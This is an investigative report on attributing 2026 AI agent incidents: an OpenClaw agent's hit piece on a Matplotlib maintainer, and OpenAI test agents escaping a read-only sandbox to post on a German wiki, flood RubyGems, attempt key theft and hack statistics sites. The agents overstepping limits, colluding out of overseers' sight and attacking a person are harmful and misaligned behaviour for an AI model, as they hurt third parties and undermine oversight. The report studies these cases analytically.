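Some owners also let their OpenClaw agents operate on websites other than Moltbook. In February 2026, one of these agents published an attack on a software developer who had refused its code. The developer, Scott Shambaugh, collected the evidence on whether a person had directed the attack, and later heard from someone who said they ran the agent.

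Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, and because he had written up the task as practice for newcomers. The AI agent behind the account, which used the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it from the closed request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent researched his past work and personal information, then accused him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice. The agent later apologised.

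### Signs that an AI agent did the work

With a reader's help, Shambaugh charted the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The code request, the attack and the apology all happened during these 59 hours, with the attack about eight hours in.

Nobody works at regular intervals for 59 hours without sleep, so software must have carried out much of this activity. But an operator could have sent the agent an instruction at any point. Eight hours after a Tuesday evening start is early on Wednesday morning, when an operator in the same time zone as the chart may well have been asleep. That would be real evidence against human direction. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them, to avoid a witch hunt, so outsiders can't check the operator's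 local time. He also tried to analyse the account's activity by time of day, but he thought the results mostly showed when Americans were online, because the agent was often responding to other people.

The agent also wrote quickly. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second long post published after the attack, it claimed to have gone from submitting the code to a "full-on public battle" in two hours. Shambaugh thought a person could not have done the research and written both posts by hand that quickly. A person using a chatbot could have, though.

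*Two Hours of War* contains details that point more specifically to an agent. It lists the commands used to research Shambaugh and the problems that came up. The GitHub program wasn't where the agent expected, the first link to the attack was wrong, and the agent saved the attack in two folders because it was unsure which one the website used. A person would be unlikely to include such details in an angry manifesto. But a model wrote this list too, and commands that only look up information leave no public trace, so outsiders can't confirm that the agent ran them. *Two Hours of War* doesn't mention any instruction from an operator, but the agent might have received one and not mentioned it.

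Shambaugh found hallucinated details in the attack. Readers can check a related claim in *Two Hours of War*, where the agent listed a "36% speedup" as the result of its work and complained that Shambaugh's own 25% improvement had been accepted. The forum user nimble pointed out that the agent's code request took its timings from the task description. Shambaugh had written that description and done the benchmarking himself, so the agent was using his measurements to argue that its work was better than his. The claim is weak evidence of AI use because a careless or dishonest person could have made it too.

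The style is stronger evidence. The agent's posts had em dashes, bold text, short lead-in questions, lists and headings, and their tone was equally serious on every point. The statement that the operator later published was rambling and had spelling errors. It had curly apostrophes, which word processors usually insert, while the agent's posts had straight ones. Shambaugh reasonably inferred that the operator had written the statement separately and pasted it in. This suggests that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the statement, but the attack would have had the same style even if that person had ordered it.

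### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders for almost everything, and blog frequently about its work and its interactions on GitHub. They said they usually sent "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator would tell it to respond without asking them.

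On this account, the operator set a broad goal, left most of the steps to the agent and declined to approve its replies. The operator said they hadn't read the attack before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they said, they told it only to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which applied only if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

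The operator almost certainly left the word "not" out of their central denial. Between denying that they had ordered the attack and denying that they had reviewed it, they wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest of the statement if read literally. The statement is so carelessly written that it would be unwise to rely much on its exact wording.

The account also allows for a middle case in which the agent reported that Shambaugh had closed its request and the operator replied "respond how you want", one of the messages they said they typically sent. The operator would then have prompted a response without choosing an attack. That counts as direction if the question is who started the response, but not if it is who decided its content.

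Outsiders cannot verify the account. Publishing the statement on the agent's blog showed that its author controlled the blog, but not that the statement was true. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub. The operator's messages and the agent's session transcripts would be much better evidence. An operator could edit their own copies, so the evidence would be stronger still if a model provider's records matched them.

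Provider records would be incomplete. The operator said they had switched among models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The switching also weakens any claim about which model family wrote the attack, since different models may have written the code request, the attack and the apology. One reader of Shambaugh's blog guessed "Qwen K2 Instruct", which seems to combine the names of models from two companies.

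The agent's own statements are no more reliable. In a later GitHub comment, it wrote that it had been "deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which identified the agent as its own operator. It added that, after the incident, MJ had told it to work out issues with maintainers and not to "waste tokens arguing". Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against putting much weight on it, but later counted the agent's remarks about the timing of this guidance as evidence of autonomy. The operator remembered making only a single remark about professionalism in response to the criticism, which does not match this guidance. The operator may have sent both messages at different times, or the agent may have invented the one it reported.

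### The configuration file

OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality. The operator published MJ Rathbun's version, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and support free speech. It also included the rule "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh noted that the file contained no conventional jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

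The agent had published nearly the same file, without its last several lines, in a post on its blog. This makes it less likely that the operator invented the file at the last minute, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the operator could also upload to the blog.

Shambaugh considered two ways the file could have led to an autonomous attack. The operator may have written a combative personality, or the agent may have made itself more combative over time, since the file allowed it to edit its own description. The operator said they didn't know when two of the most relevant instructions, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had appeared or changed. They also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents.

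Small errors suggest that a person wrote at least some of the file. The opening has "Your" for "You're", and the free speech instruction misspells "amendment". In Shambaugh's copy, "Don't stand down" is the only instruction with curly apostrophes, which he also noticed in the operator's statement. Both of the instructions that the operator couldn't account for therefore show possible signs of human writing. The apostrophes are weak evidence, because copying can change them, and an agent could have copied the line from a web page. But an agent editing its own file seems unlikely to misspell "amendment" unless it was copying someone else's mistake.

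The file also told the agent to notify its user of any changes, so if the agent added the two instructions, it should have sent the operator a message about each one. Either the agent didn't follow this rule, the operator ignored or forgot the messages, or the operator wrote the instructions.

The file also affected how easily investigators could recognise the agent's writing. It banned stock openings such as "Great question" and "I'd be happy to help", and told the agent to swear when it suited the situation, so an analyst who relied on polite chatbot phrases could have missed the agent. But the file didn't mention em dashes, headings or bold text, and these remained in the posts.

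The agent didn't follow the file consistently either. The file included an instruction to be brief, but the attack ran to 1,100 words. Nobody knows how often an agent with these instructions would attack someone who refused its code, even if the file looks like an obvious cause in hindsight. Researchers could run such an agent on a closed network with each of several models, reject its code many times and count the attacks. Without that figure, the file shows how an autonomous attack could have happened but is little evidence that one did.

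### What the odds depend on

Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator didn't order, review or approve the attack. He gave a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a person posed as an AI, either writing the attack personally or manually prompting a chatbot for it.

Most of the evidence makes a human impostor less likely without helping to choose between the other two explanations:

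| Evidence | Agent or human impostor? | Autonomous or directed? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of regular activity | Strongly favours an agent | About equally likely, since an instruction takes seconds to send |
| Long posts written quickly, in an AI style, with confabulations | Rules out a person typing, but not a person with a chatbot | About equally likely |
| Commands and tool errors | Favours an agent | About equally likely |
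| The operator's denial | Slightly favours an agent | Slightly favours autonomy, though a guilty operator would also deny it |
| The combative configuration file | Slightly favours an agent, if genuine | Slightly favours autonomy, if genuine |
| An apology and no further attacks | Little help | Slightly favours autonomy, because a troll would probably have continued |
| The attack stayed online after the apology | Little help | About equally likely |

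These ratings are subjective judgements. Shambaugh took the attack staying online as a sign that the operator was absent. But the operator admitted reading the agent's reports of the reaction and keeping the agent running for days, so they were present and left the post up anyway.

The most striking evidence does little to show whether the operator directed the agent, as a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. Treat the long activity record, the fast posts and the AI style as one piece of evidence, and suppose it has a 90% chance of appearing if the agent acted autonomously, 80% if the operator directed it and 5% if a person posed as an AI. The probabilities become about 51%, 46% and 3%. The evidence makes an impostor unlikely, but the likelihood ratio between autonomy and direction is only 1.125.

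Shambaugh's figures make autonomy 3.75 times as likely as direction. Reaching that from this example would take a further combined ratio of about 3.3, mainly from the operator's word, the configuration file and the apology, or from a prior belief that people usually let OpenClaw agents run unattended. His 75% is a reasonable personal estimate, but it depends much more on trusting an anonymous person than readers of the 59-hour chart might think.

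Shambaugh also listed some evidence against autonomy. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread on the discussion site Hacker News, which could have given the operator a motive, though he thought unrelated opportunists had more likely created it. To support the impostor explanation, he cited an estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots, but noted that this might include people who prompted real agents. The estimate apparently comes from Li's Moltbook study, which measured only how irregularly accounts posted, so it is a poor guide to how common impostors are.

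### Fabricated quotes in the news coverage

News coverage of the attack soon included another confabulation. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article with several quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI tools, and guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page. He didn't know whether the reporters had used the chatbot only to find quotations or to write the whole article. One of his readers wondered whether Ars Technica was generating articles with no human prompting.

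Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article two days later and confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* how Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, explained the error. Edwards said he was ill and had tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the original. He also said he and his colleague had written the article themselves.

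The invented quotations correctly indicated that someone had used AI and that nobody had properly checked them against the source. They would have been very misleading as evidence that an AI had written the article on its own. Unlike the agent's operator, Edwards gave his explanation under his own name, and his employer, Ars Technica, had confirmed the main error. But he had a reason to present the error as an accident, and Ars Technica later dismissed him.

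### The role-play explanation

Some readers doubted from the start that the agent had acted alone. In a comment on *Malicious AI*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier, 2026), a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but added that an owner could easily prompt one to do it while keeping full control.

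A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as Évelyne proposed a more detailed explanation, in which the operator was role-playing. In this account, the operator had created a character they enjoyed, a gifted scientific programmer, and contributing to real software made the game more absorbing. When Shambaugh rejected the character because it was an AI, the operator took this personally and prompted the agent to retaliate. Évelyne pointed to a sharp difference in tone between the attack and the agent's other posts. Based on experience with Claude Opus, Évelyne also doubted that a model would produce the attack unprompted.

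The change in tone is weak evidence because the operator switched among models, which could also have caused it. The subject could have too, since a post about a rejection is likely to sound angrier than one about fixing bugs. Évelyne's experience may not apply, because no outsider knows which model wrote the attack.

But the role-play explanation weakens two of Shambaugh's arguments for autonomy. He noted that there was little reason to expect the attack to go viral, and that the apology didn't fit a trolling motive. Both points are evidence against someone who wanted attention or amusement, but much weaker evidence against someone who felt insulted, since an angry person may lash out without expecting a large audience and regret it the next day. This explanation is part of the 20% that Shambaugh gave to direction by the operator, and that figure may be somewhat low.

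### Whether the degree of autonomy matters

Shambaugh's main reply to the sceptics was that it matters less than they think whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent chose it. The first would mean that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people with little effort, and the second that software had responded to an obstacle by attacking the person responsible. He considered both possibilities serious, and argued that an agent that can drift into such behaviour would also be easy to push into it deliberately. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

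A reader who signed as "ag" disagreed, arguing that vagueness about human involvement lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a software error. The reader also questioned Shambaugh's claim that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack through their websites, suggesting that someone might get much the same text by asking for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a smear.

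Shambaugh is right that the harm to him was the same whether the agent or its operator chose the attack. Who chose it matters more for deciding how to respond. Requiring a person to approve each post before publication could prevent an attack that the agent chose alone, but an operator who wanted the attack would approve it. Stopping that operator would require a way to identify them.

The main obstacle in this case was identifying the operator. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026) uses the incident to study situations in which nobody can be held to account for an AI system's actions. The only identifiable actor was the agent, which had a human-sounding name and a public history. The paper describes the attack as autonomous, but it relies on Shambaugh's report of the incident, so its description isn't separate evidence of autonomy.

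## The RubyGems and wiki incidents of 2026, traced to OpenAI agents

MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, so nobody could check their account of the attack on Shambaugh. In two other incidents of 2026, outside researchers named OpenAI as the operator, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. One involved junk packages on RubyGems, a site where programmers share add-on code for the Ruby language, and the other involved messages on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Security analysts had examined the RubyGems packages in May and blamed an unknown attacker. Other researchers linked the packages to OpenAI four months later.

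### An unknown attacker with unclear aims

On 11 and 12 May, new accounts flooded RubyGems with packages. A member of its security team called this a "major malicious attack", and the site stopped accepting new users for four days. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed "threat actors" who seemed to be targeting RubyGems itself rather than its users. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported an attack on the site's engineers and staff.

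On 13 May the security company Socket named part of the flood GemStuffer. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Joseph Edwards, 2026) described more than 100 packages with scripts that copied pages from the websites of three London councils, then published the copies on RubyGems as new packages. The pages were mostly public meeting calendars and agendas, and The Hacker News pointed out that this made the attacker's goals hard to understand.

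Edwards suggested four explanations: spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, a deliberate test of how to abuse a package site, or an automated scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk) that used RubyGems for storage. The scraper explanation was close to what researchers later found. But Edwards also drew conclusions about the person behind the code, and his observations can mean something different if AI agents wrote it:

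| What Edwards observed | His interpretation in May | A possible interpretation if agents wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A file command that avoids errors with unusual characters | "Confident, experienced Ruby authorship" | A model that learned good Ruby practice from other people's code |
| Correct permissions on a login file | Someone who had tried the technique before | A model that knew the rule, or an agent that read an error message and fixed the problem |
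| Three separate access keys | An attacker who wanted to keep going if one key stopped working | Several agents with separate accounts |
| Package names such as "lambeth71b" | A label for the campaign | An agent numbering its attempts |
| Bulk copying of council pages | Possibly a show of ability against government systems | A search for answers to ordinary questions |

Edwards described the code accurately but, much like VoidLink's first analysts, mistakenly treated skill as a sign of a human programmer. He was right to call the mechanics of the campaign "intentional", but an agent pursuing a goal also takes steps that look deliberate. Socket assumed that someone had planted the scripts on a victim's computer and advised companies to find out how, so some may have looked for a break-in that hadn't happened.

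Unlike Edwards, the later researchers had the advantage of a precedent. By September they knew that OpenAI's test agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the evidence in the packages was 100 times as likely if an AI company's own agents had created them. An analyst who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 would then put the probability of that at about 9%, while one who started with odds of 1 to 10 would put it at about 91%.

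### Linking the packages to OpenAI

In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, published on 11 September 2026, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx counted more than 2,000 packages from 11 and 12 May, another five from late May and 83 from 18 June. They also found that agents had tried to steal other users' access keys, though they couldn't tell whether any attempt had worked.

They ran some of the packages through the detector Pangram, which labelled them 100% AI-generated. They acknowledged that this was evidence of AI use but didn't link the packages to OpenAI. The result is also less certain than the percentage suggests, because the published tests of Pangram used prose, and these packages contained code and copied web pages.

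Hundreds of the packages had "oai", a common abbreviation of OpenAI, in their names. Fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one had a contact email address beginning with "openai". Most of the more than 2,000 packages probably had no such label.

The remaining evidence came from comparing the packages with posts on the German wiki, which the same researchers had linked to OpenAI a week earlier. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes their findings. The June packages accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages accessed different but similar files, mostly from British local government. Across the whole set, 1,397 packages mentioned a web page retrieval service that the wiki agents had also used heavily.

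The 49 shared files are by far the most specific of these links, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to want the same obscure statistics. But they directly connect only the small June batch to the wiki. For the May packages, which did the damage, the case depends on the "oai" names, the retrieval service and the type of information. The retrieval service appears in up to two-thirds of the packages, but it is weaker evidence than the files because other people's agents can use it too.

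In a blog post, Willison (2026) found the shared targets and methods more convincing than the names or the AI-written code, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The RubyGems attribution therefore depended on the wiki attribution, so if the researchers had named the wrong company for the wiki incident, they would probably have done the same for RubyGems.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a dormant wiki

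On 4 September 2026, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most were on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki with only 20 edits in the previous decade. The site's administrator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history.

The agents were answering questions, usually in a series of five, that required looking up facts online. In one example, they had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 40 minutes, then about a minute for a follow-up question. They used the wiki to pool answers and ask one another for help. The researchers believe the test allowed agents to read websites but not to write on them, and that the agents found a way around the restriction.

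*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that the agents gave themselves about 3,700 different names, or roughly one for every five posts. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

The wiki also kept the network addresses of its visitors. About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service that OpenAI often uses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. This is good evidence that the agents ran in a data centre, but weak evidence that they belonged to OpenAI, since anyone can rent computers from Azure. The large number of edits adds little, because they could all reflect one operator's choice of cloud service.

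The first visit from an address that the researchers connected to OpenAI came on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, the site received visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had discovered the messages and probably intervened.

The timing could still be a coincidence. If the agents were equally likely to stop on any of 30 days, the chance that they would stop on the day of the first visit or the day after would be about 7%. But activity had jumped sharply on 16 June, which may have attracted OpenAI's attention. If the jump came from a batch of tests that was due to end within about a week anyway, the chance would be 2 in 7, or about 29%.

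### How much each item is worth

The evidence from the two incidents varies in how much it contributes to each of the three questions. The ratings below are judgements, and they leave out OpenAI's later statements:

| Evidence | Did anyone use an AI? | Whose model was it? | How much did people direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed rounds of questions on the wiki | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| 49 files shared by the wiki agents and the June packages | Strong | Strong, but only through the wiki case | Moderate |
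| Great effort to copy public information | Moderate | None | Moderate |
| Similar files and tools in the May packages | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Pangram's verdict on some packages | Moderate | None | None |
| OpenAI-related visits followed by a sudden stop | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Names that refer to OpenAI | Weak | Moderate | None |
| Microsoft Azure addresses | Weak | Weak | None |

The evidence indicates which company made the model, but not which model it was. OpenAI sells access to its models, so a customer could have run agents that called themselves "oai". The sudden stop doesn't fully rule this out, because OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses its service. The timed questions make a test inside the company more likely, but other companies and universities test agents too.

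### OpenAI's confirmations

OpenAI responded to the wiki report within a day, saying on Saturday 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company considered the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI also acknowledged not having disclosed it publicly.

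OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. Reuters' sources inside the company said they had known about the agents for weeks. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. If the report had arrived before 4 September, that would have proved the company knew about the incident before the researchers published.

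OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems case within three days of the researchers' report. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible.

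| | Wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' report | 4 September | 11 September |
| OpenAI's confirmation | 5 September | By 14 September |
| What OpenAI confirmed | Its agents had used wiki sites as message boards | Its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and retrieve public information |
| What the quoted statements left open | What OpenAI knew, and when | Which packages its agents uploaded, and whether they tried to steal access keys |

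Both statements are good evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI, since the company had little reason to accept blame for someone else's agents. There is more reason to doubt the phrase "benign tasks", because it makes the company look better. The phrase is consistent with the council calendars, but it describes what the agents were trying to find out, not what they did to RubyGems in the process.

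The statements also don't confirm everything in the researchers' reports. For example, OpenAI did not give the dates of its agents' activity on RubyGems, so its confirmation may cover the June packages but not every package in the May flood. Attributing the rest to OpenAI's agents still depends on the researchers' own evidence.

### Why the names were persuasive

Anyone can type "oai" into a package name. Some of the agents impersonated the wiki's moderators, so the names they used were not reliable. Another company's model might also have called itself an OpenAI agent by mistake.

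The names were still fairly convincing because of when and where they appeared. A false flag works only if somebody sees it, and these names were on junk packages that hardly anyone downloaded and a wiki that hardly anyone visited. The security company Strobes listed one of the packages, "oaidx6135652", as ordinary malware on 7 July in *MAL-2026-8174* (2026), without suggesting who had made it. That was two months before the public reports, so nobody could have invented the name afterwards to fit the story.

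The package and account names were inconsistent, and many did not refer to OpenAI at all. This fits many agents separately making up labels for practical reasons better than someone planting a clue. A forger who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would probably have drawn attention to the packages or used the company's full name.

The earlier formula for planted evidence shows how much the timing matters. In a made-up example, a group of OpenAI agents has a 50% chance of leaving many names like these, and a group of other agents has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake. If somebody plants such names in 0.5% of the other cases, the names are about 33 times as likely with OpenAI's agents as with others. After the September reports, anyone could copy the names as a joke or to mislead researchers. If people plant them in 20% of the other cases, the ratio falls to about 2.4.

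Names also affected which cases researchers found. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He was also the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. If he found those packages by searching for "oai", the label helped select the case, and its presence there would be much less surprising than if he had found them another way. The 49 shared files have the same problem only if he searched for those too.

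### Ordinary questions and extreme methods

The subject of the work was better evidence of how much a human directed it than the AI style of the code was, because few criminals would attack a package site to get Southwark council's January calendar.

Such a mismatch suggests that the goal and the steps came from different sources. Somebody wanted the answer to a simple question, and an agent that couldn't get it easily took absurdly disproportionate steps. This mismatch is one of the signs that the experts in Bollinger et al. trusted most.

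The mismatch alone doesn't rule out a careful human tester, who might also choose harmless public data to demonstrate an attack. This was one of Edwards's four explanations. The wiki posts make it much less likely, because they contained series of questions with time limits, and agents asking one another for the answers. A person testing RubyGems would have had no reason to write thousands of messages about the statistics needed for a quiz set by someone else.

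The posts provide different amounts of evidence about the four parts of human direction:

- **Setting the goal:** People, or software that people had written, set the questions and the time limits.
- **Choosing the steps:** The agents apparently decided to share answers and to use outside websites for this. No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI told them to.
- **Approving the actions:** A time limit of about a minute left little room for a person to approve each action. The number of agents makes individual approval even less plausible.
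- **Checking the results:** OpenAI probably scored the answers automatically, but a correct answer wouldn't have revealed that an agent had copied it from another agent. The visits in June suggest that staff eventually looked at the posts themselves.

The agents also adapted when people interfered. After the wiki's administrator began deleting pages, one agent noticed and made a backup for the others. A script could have made regular backups, but this agent responded to an event the test's designers probably hadn't planned for. The backup is therefore better evidence than the number of posts that a model was choosing its own steps.

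The agents still depended on OpenAI, which built the test, ran the agents and could stop them. In both incidents, people therefore had close control over the goal but very little over the steps. Willison called the wiki case an "accidental cyberattack" in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

### A comment about a "malicious" script

Willison found a comment in one of the RubyGems packages that described the script as a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs". A crawler is a program that collects information from page after page, and "exfil" is short for exfiltration, secretly taking data out of a system. Edwards had also listed files with names such as "evil.rb" and "exploit.rb".

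In May, a comment like this would have looked like a confession by a human attacker. If an agent wrote it, the meaning is less clear. The agent may have recognised that it was misusing someone else's system, or it may have chosen the word because similar code in its training data came from security articles, where "malicious" is a normal technical label. The comment isn't good evidence of AI authorship either, because security researchers regularly call their own harmless demonstrations "evil".

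A model may also repeat words from its instructions in the comments it writes. If a person had asked for a "malicious crawler", the comment would be evidence of direct human involvement, like the prompts left in CopyCop's articles. OpenAI described the tasks as benign, which makes this unlikely, but only reading the instructions could rule it out.

Besides using the word "malicious", the comment names a council, a month and a type of document, all of which match an ordinary research question. An investigator would have learned more by using the comment to work out the task than by treating it as evidence of intent.

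### More sites and weaker links

After the wiki report became public, volunteers looked for other traces. Members of a chat group called Swarmchasers told Axios they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers couldn't connect the activity on most of the new sites to any company.

Some sites had better evidence of a connection. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents left links to help one another. On text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. A shared question this specific is better evidence than a similar name.

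After checking its own sites, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that it had found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The foundation wrote that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. That wording is suitably careful, because the foundation had focused its investigation on OpenAI's agents and so was more likely to recognise them than agents from other companies.

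### Earlier traces on urlquery.net

The research organisation Transluce looked for agents on urlquery.net, a security service that checks suspicious web addresses and publishes many of its scans. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. The agents seemed to be using the service to reach information that they couldn't get directly.

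In three cases, agents that had failed to get data by ordinary means tried to hack the site that held it:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Linked to the wiki agents? |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | The University of New Mexico's digital library | No direct link |
| 28 May | Data USA, a site for American public statistics | Yes |
| 20–21 June | The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency | Yes |

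Cable and colleagues found no sign that any attempt succeeded. The agents made only a few attempts on each site, but the public scans are incomplete, and some agents may have used private scans or other services. The tasks were unrelated to computer security.

The links to the wiki agents are based on shared targets, tactics and timing. One wiki page's name refers to Data USA, cashiers and master's degrees, so agents there were clearly working on questions about the same source. Many people use Data USA, so the shared target is weak evidence on its own. The timing adds to it, because agents had used the technique in thousands of scans since mid-April, and its use collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki.

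The agents' activity stopped on the wiki and an unrelated security service at the same time, which suggests a common cause on the agents' side. This also strengthens the explanation that OpenAI stopped them in June. The wiki's administrator could have driven them away from the wiki by deleting their pages, but that wouldn't have affected the security service. The stop could still have been the planned end of a test.

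On 23 September, the day Transluce published its study, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues thought the announcement probably overlapped with the attempt they had found, but OpenAI's acknowledgement doesn't confirm that particular attempt. The University of New Mexico case still has no direct link to OpenAI.

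The evidence is weaker for earlier activity. On 6 March an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another as each failed. Cable and colleagues regard this as unintended agent activity, partly because the same technique later appeared in the large group of scans. Bursts of requests in November 2025 for figures on theme parks and other Thai government data were simpler, and the researchers were less confident that they came from the same agents. A person with an ordinary scraping program might have sent them.

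Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned their methods over several rounds of training, since the methods became more aggressive between November and June. They say the evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The change could also have come from newer models, harder questions or a different operator. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which model made each request.

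The latest scans in the study date from 16 September, after the wiki and RubyGems reports had made the agents' habits public, so other people could have imitated those habits. The older scans are more reliable evidence in this respect, though less is known about who made them.

### What only the agents' reasoning could show

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before acting. OpenAI has this reasoning and the instructions it gave the agents, but the outside researchers had only what the agents had left on public sites. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the questions were part of training or testing. Ars Technica said the activity was probably a test of hacking ability, although the questions in the posts were about public statistics.

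The missing instructions matter most for judging human direction, because the same posts could have resulted from different instructions. The researchers inferred that OpenAI hadn't intended the agents to write on websites. If the instructions explicitly prohibited it, the agents ignored a limit that people had set. But if the instructions encouraged the agents to find an answer in any way they could, people had a larger part in what followed, even though they didn't choose the wiki or RubyGems.

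The agents' reasoning might also show whether they understood what they were doing. An agent that wrote "malicious" in a comment may have considered the harm to RubyGems and gone ahead, or may never have considered it. The reasoning might also show why agents tried to steal access keys when they needed only public information, and whether they obtained any keys. Kitts and colleagues could not determine either from the packages.

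Politicians also had trouble getting answers. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list all the websites its agents had used to coordinate, and to explain how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. The Office of Representative Casar complained in a letter that OpenAI still hadn't said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, although OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities" in a footnote to its reply. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, investigators from Redwood Research had enough access to quote the agents' reasoning as the agents joined the attack.

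## Standards of proof, proposed frameworks and provider records

Investigators rarely have access to an agent's reasoning, so most have to decide whether outside evidence is good enough for what they plan to do. A security team can reasonably suspend an account on a 30% suspicion, because it can restore the account the next day. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Shambaugh's 75% estimate that MJ Rathbun acted autonomously would meet the civil standard but not the criminal one, if a court accepted such an estimate at all.

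### What forensic scientists would ask for

Forensic scientists have long compared anonymous letters with the writing of suspects. Many now report a likelihood ratio and leave the base rate to the court, as the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended in a 2015 guideline. An expert who instead reports a 95% probability that AI wrote a script has assumed a base rate, perhaps without saying so.

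The expert also has to show that the ratios are trustworthy, by testing the method on material of known origin that resembles the case in length, language, genre and editing. A common measure of the result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) when the claim is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) when it is false]

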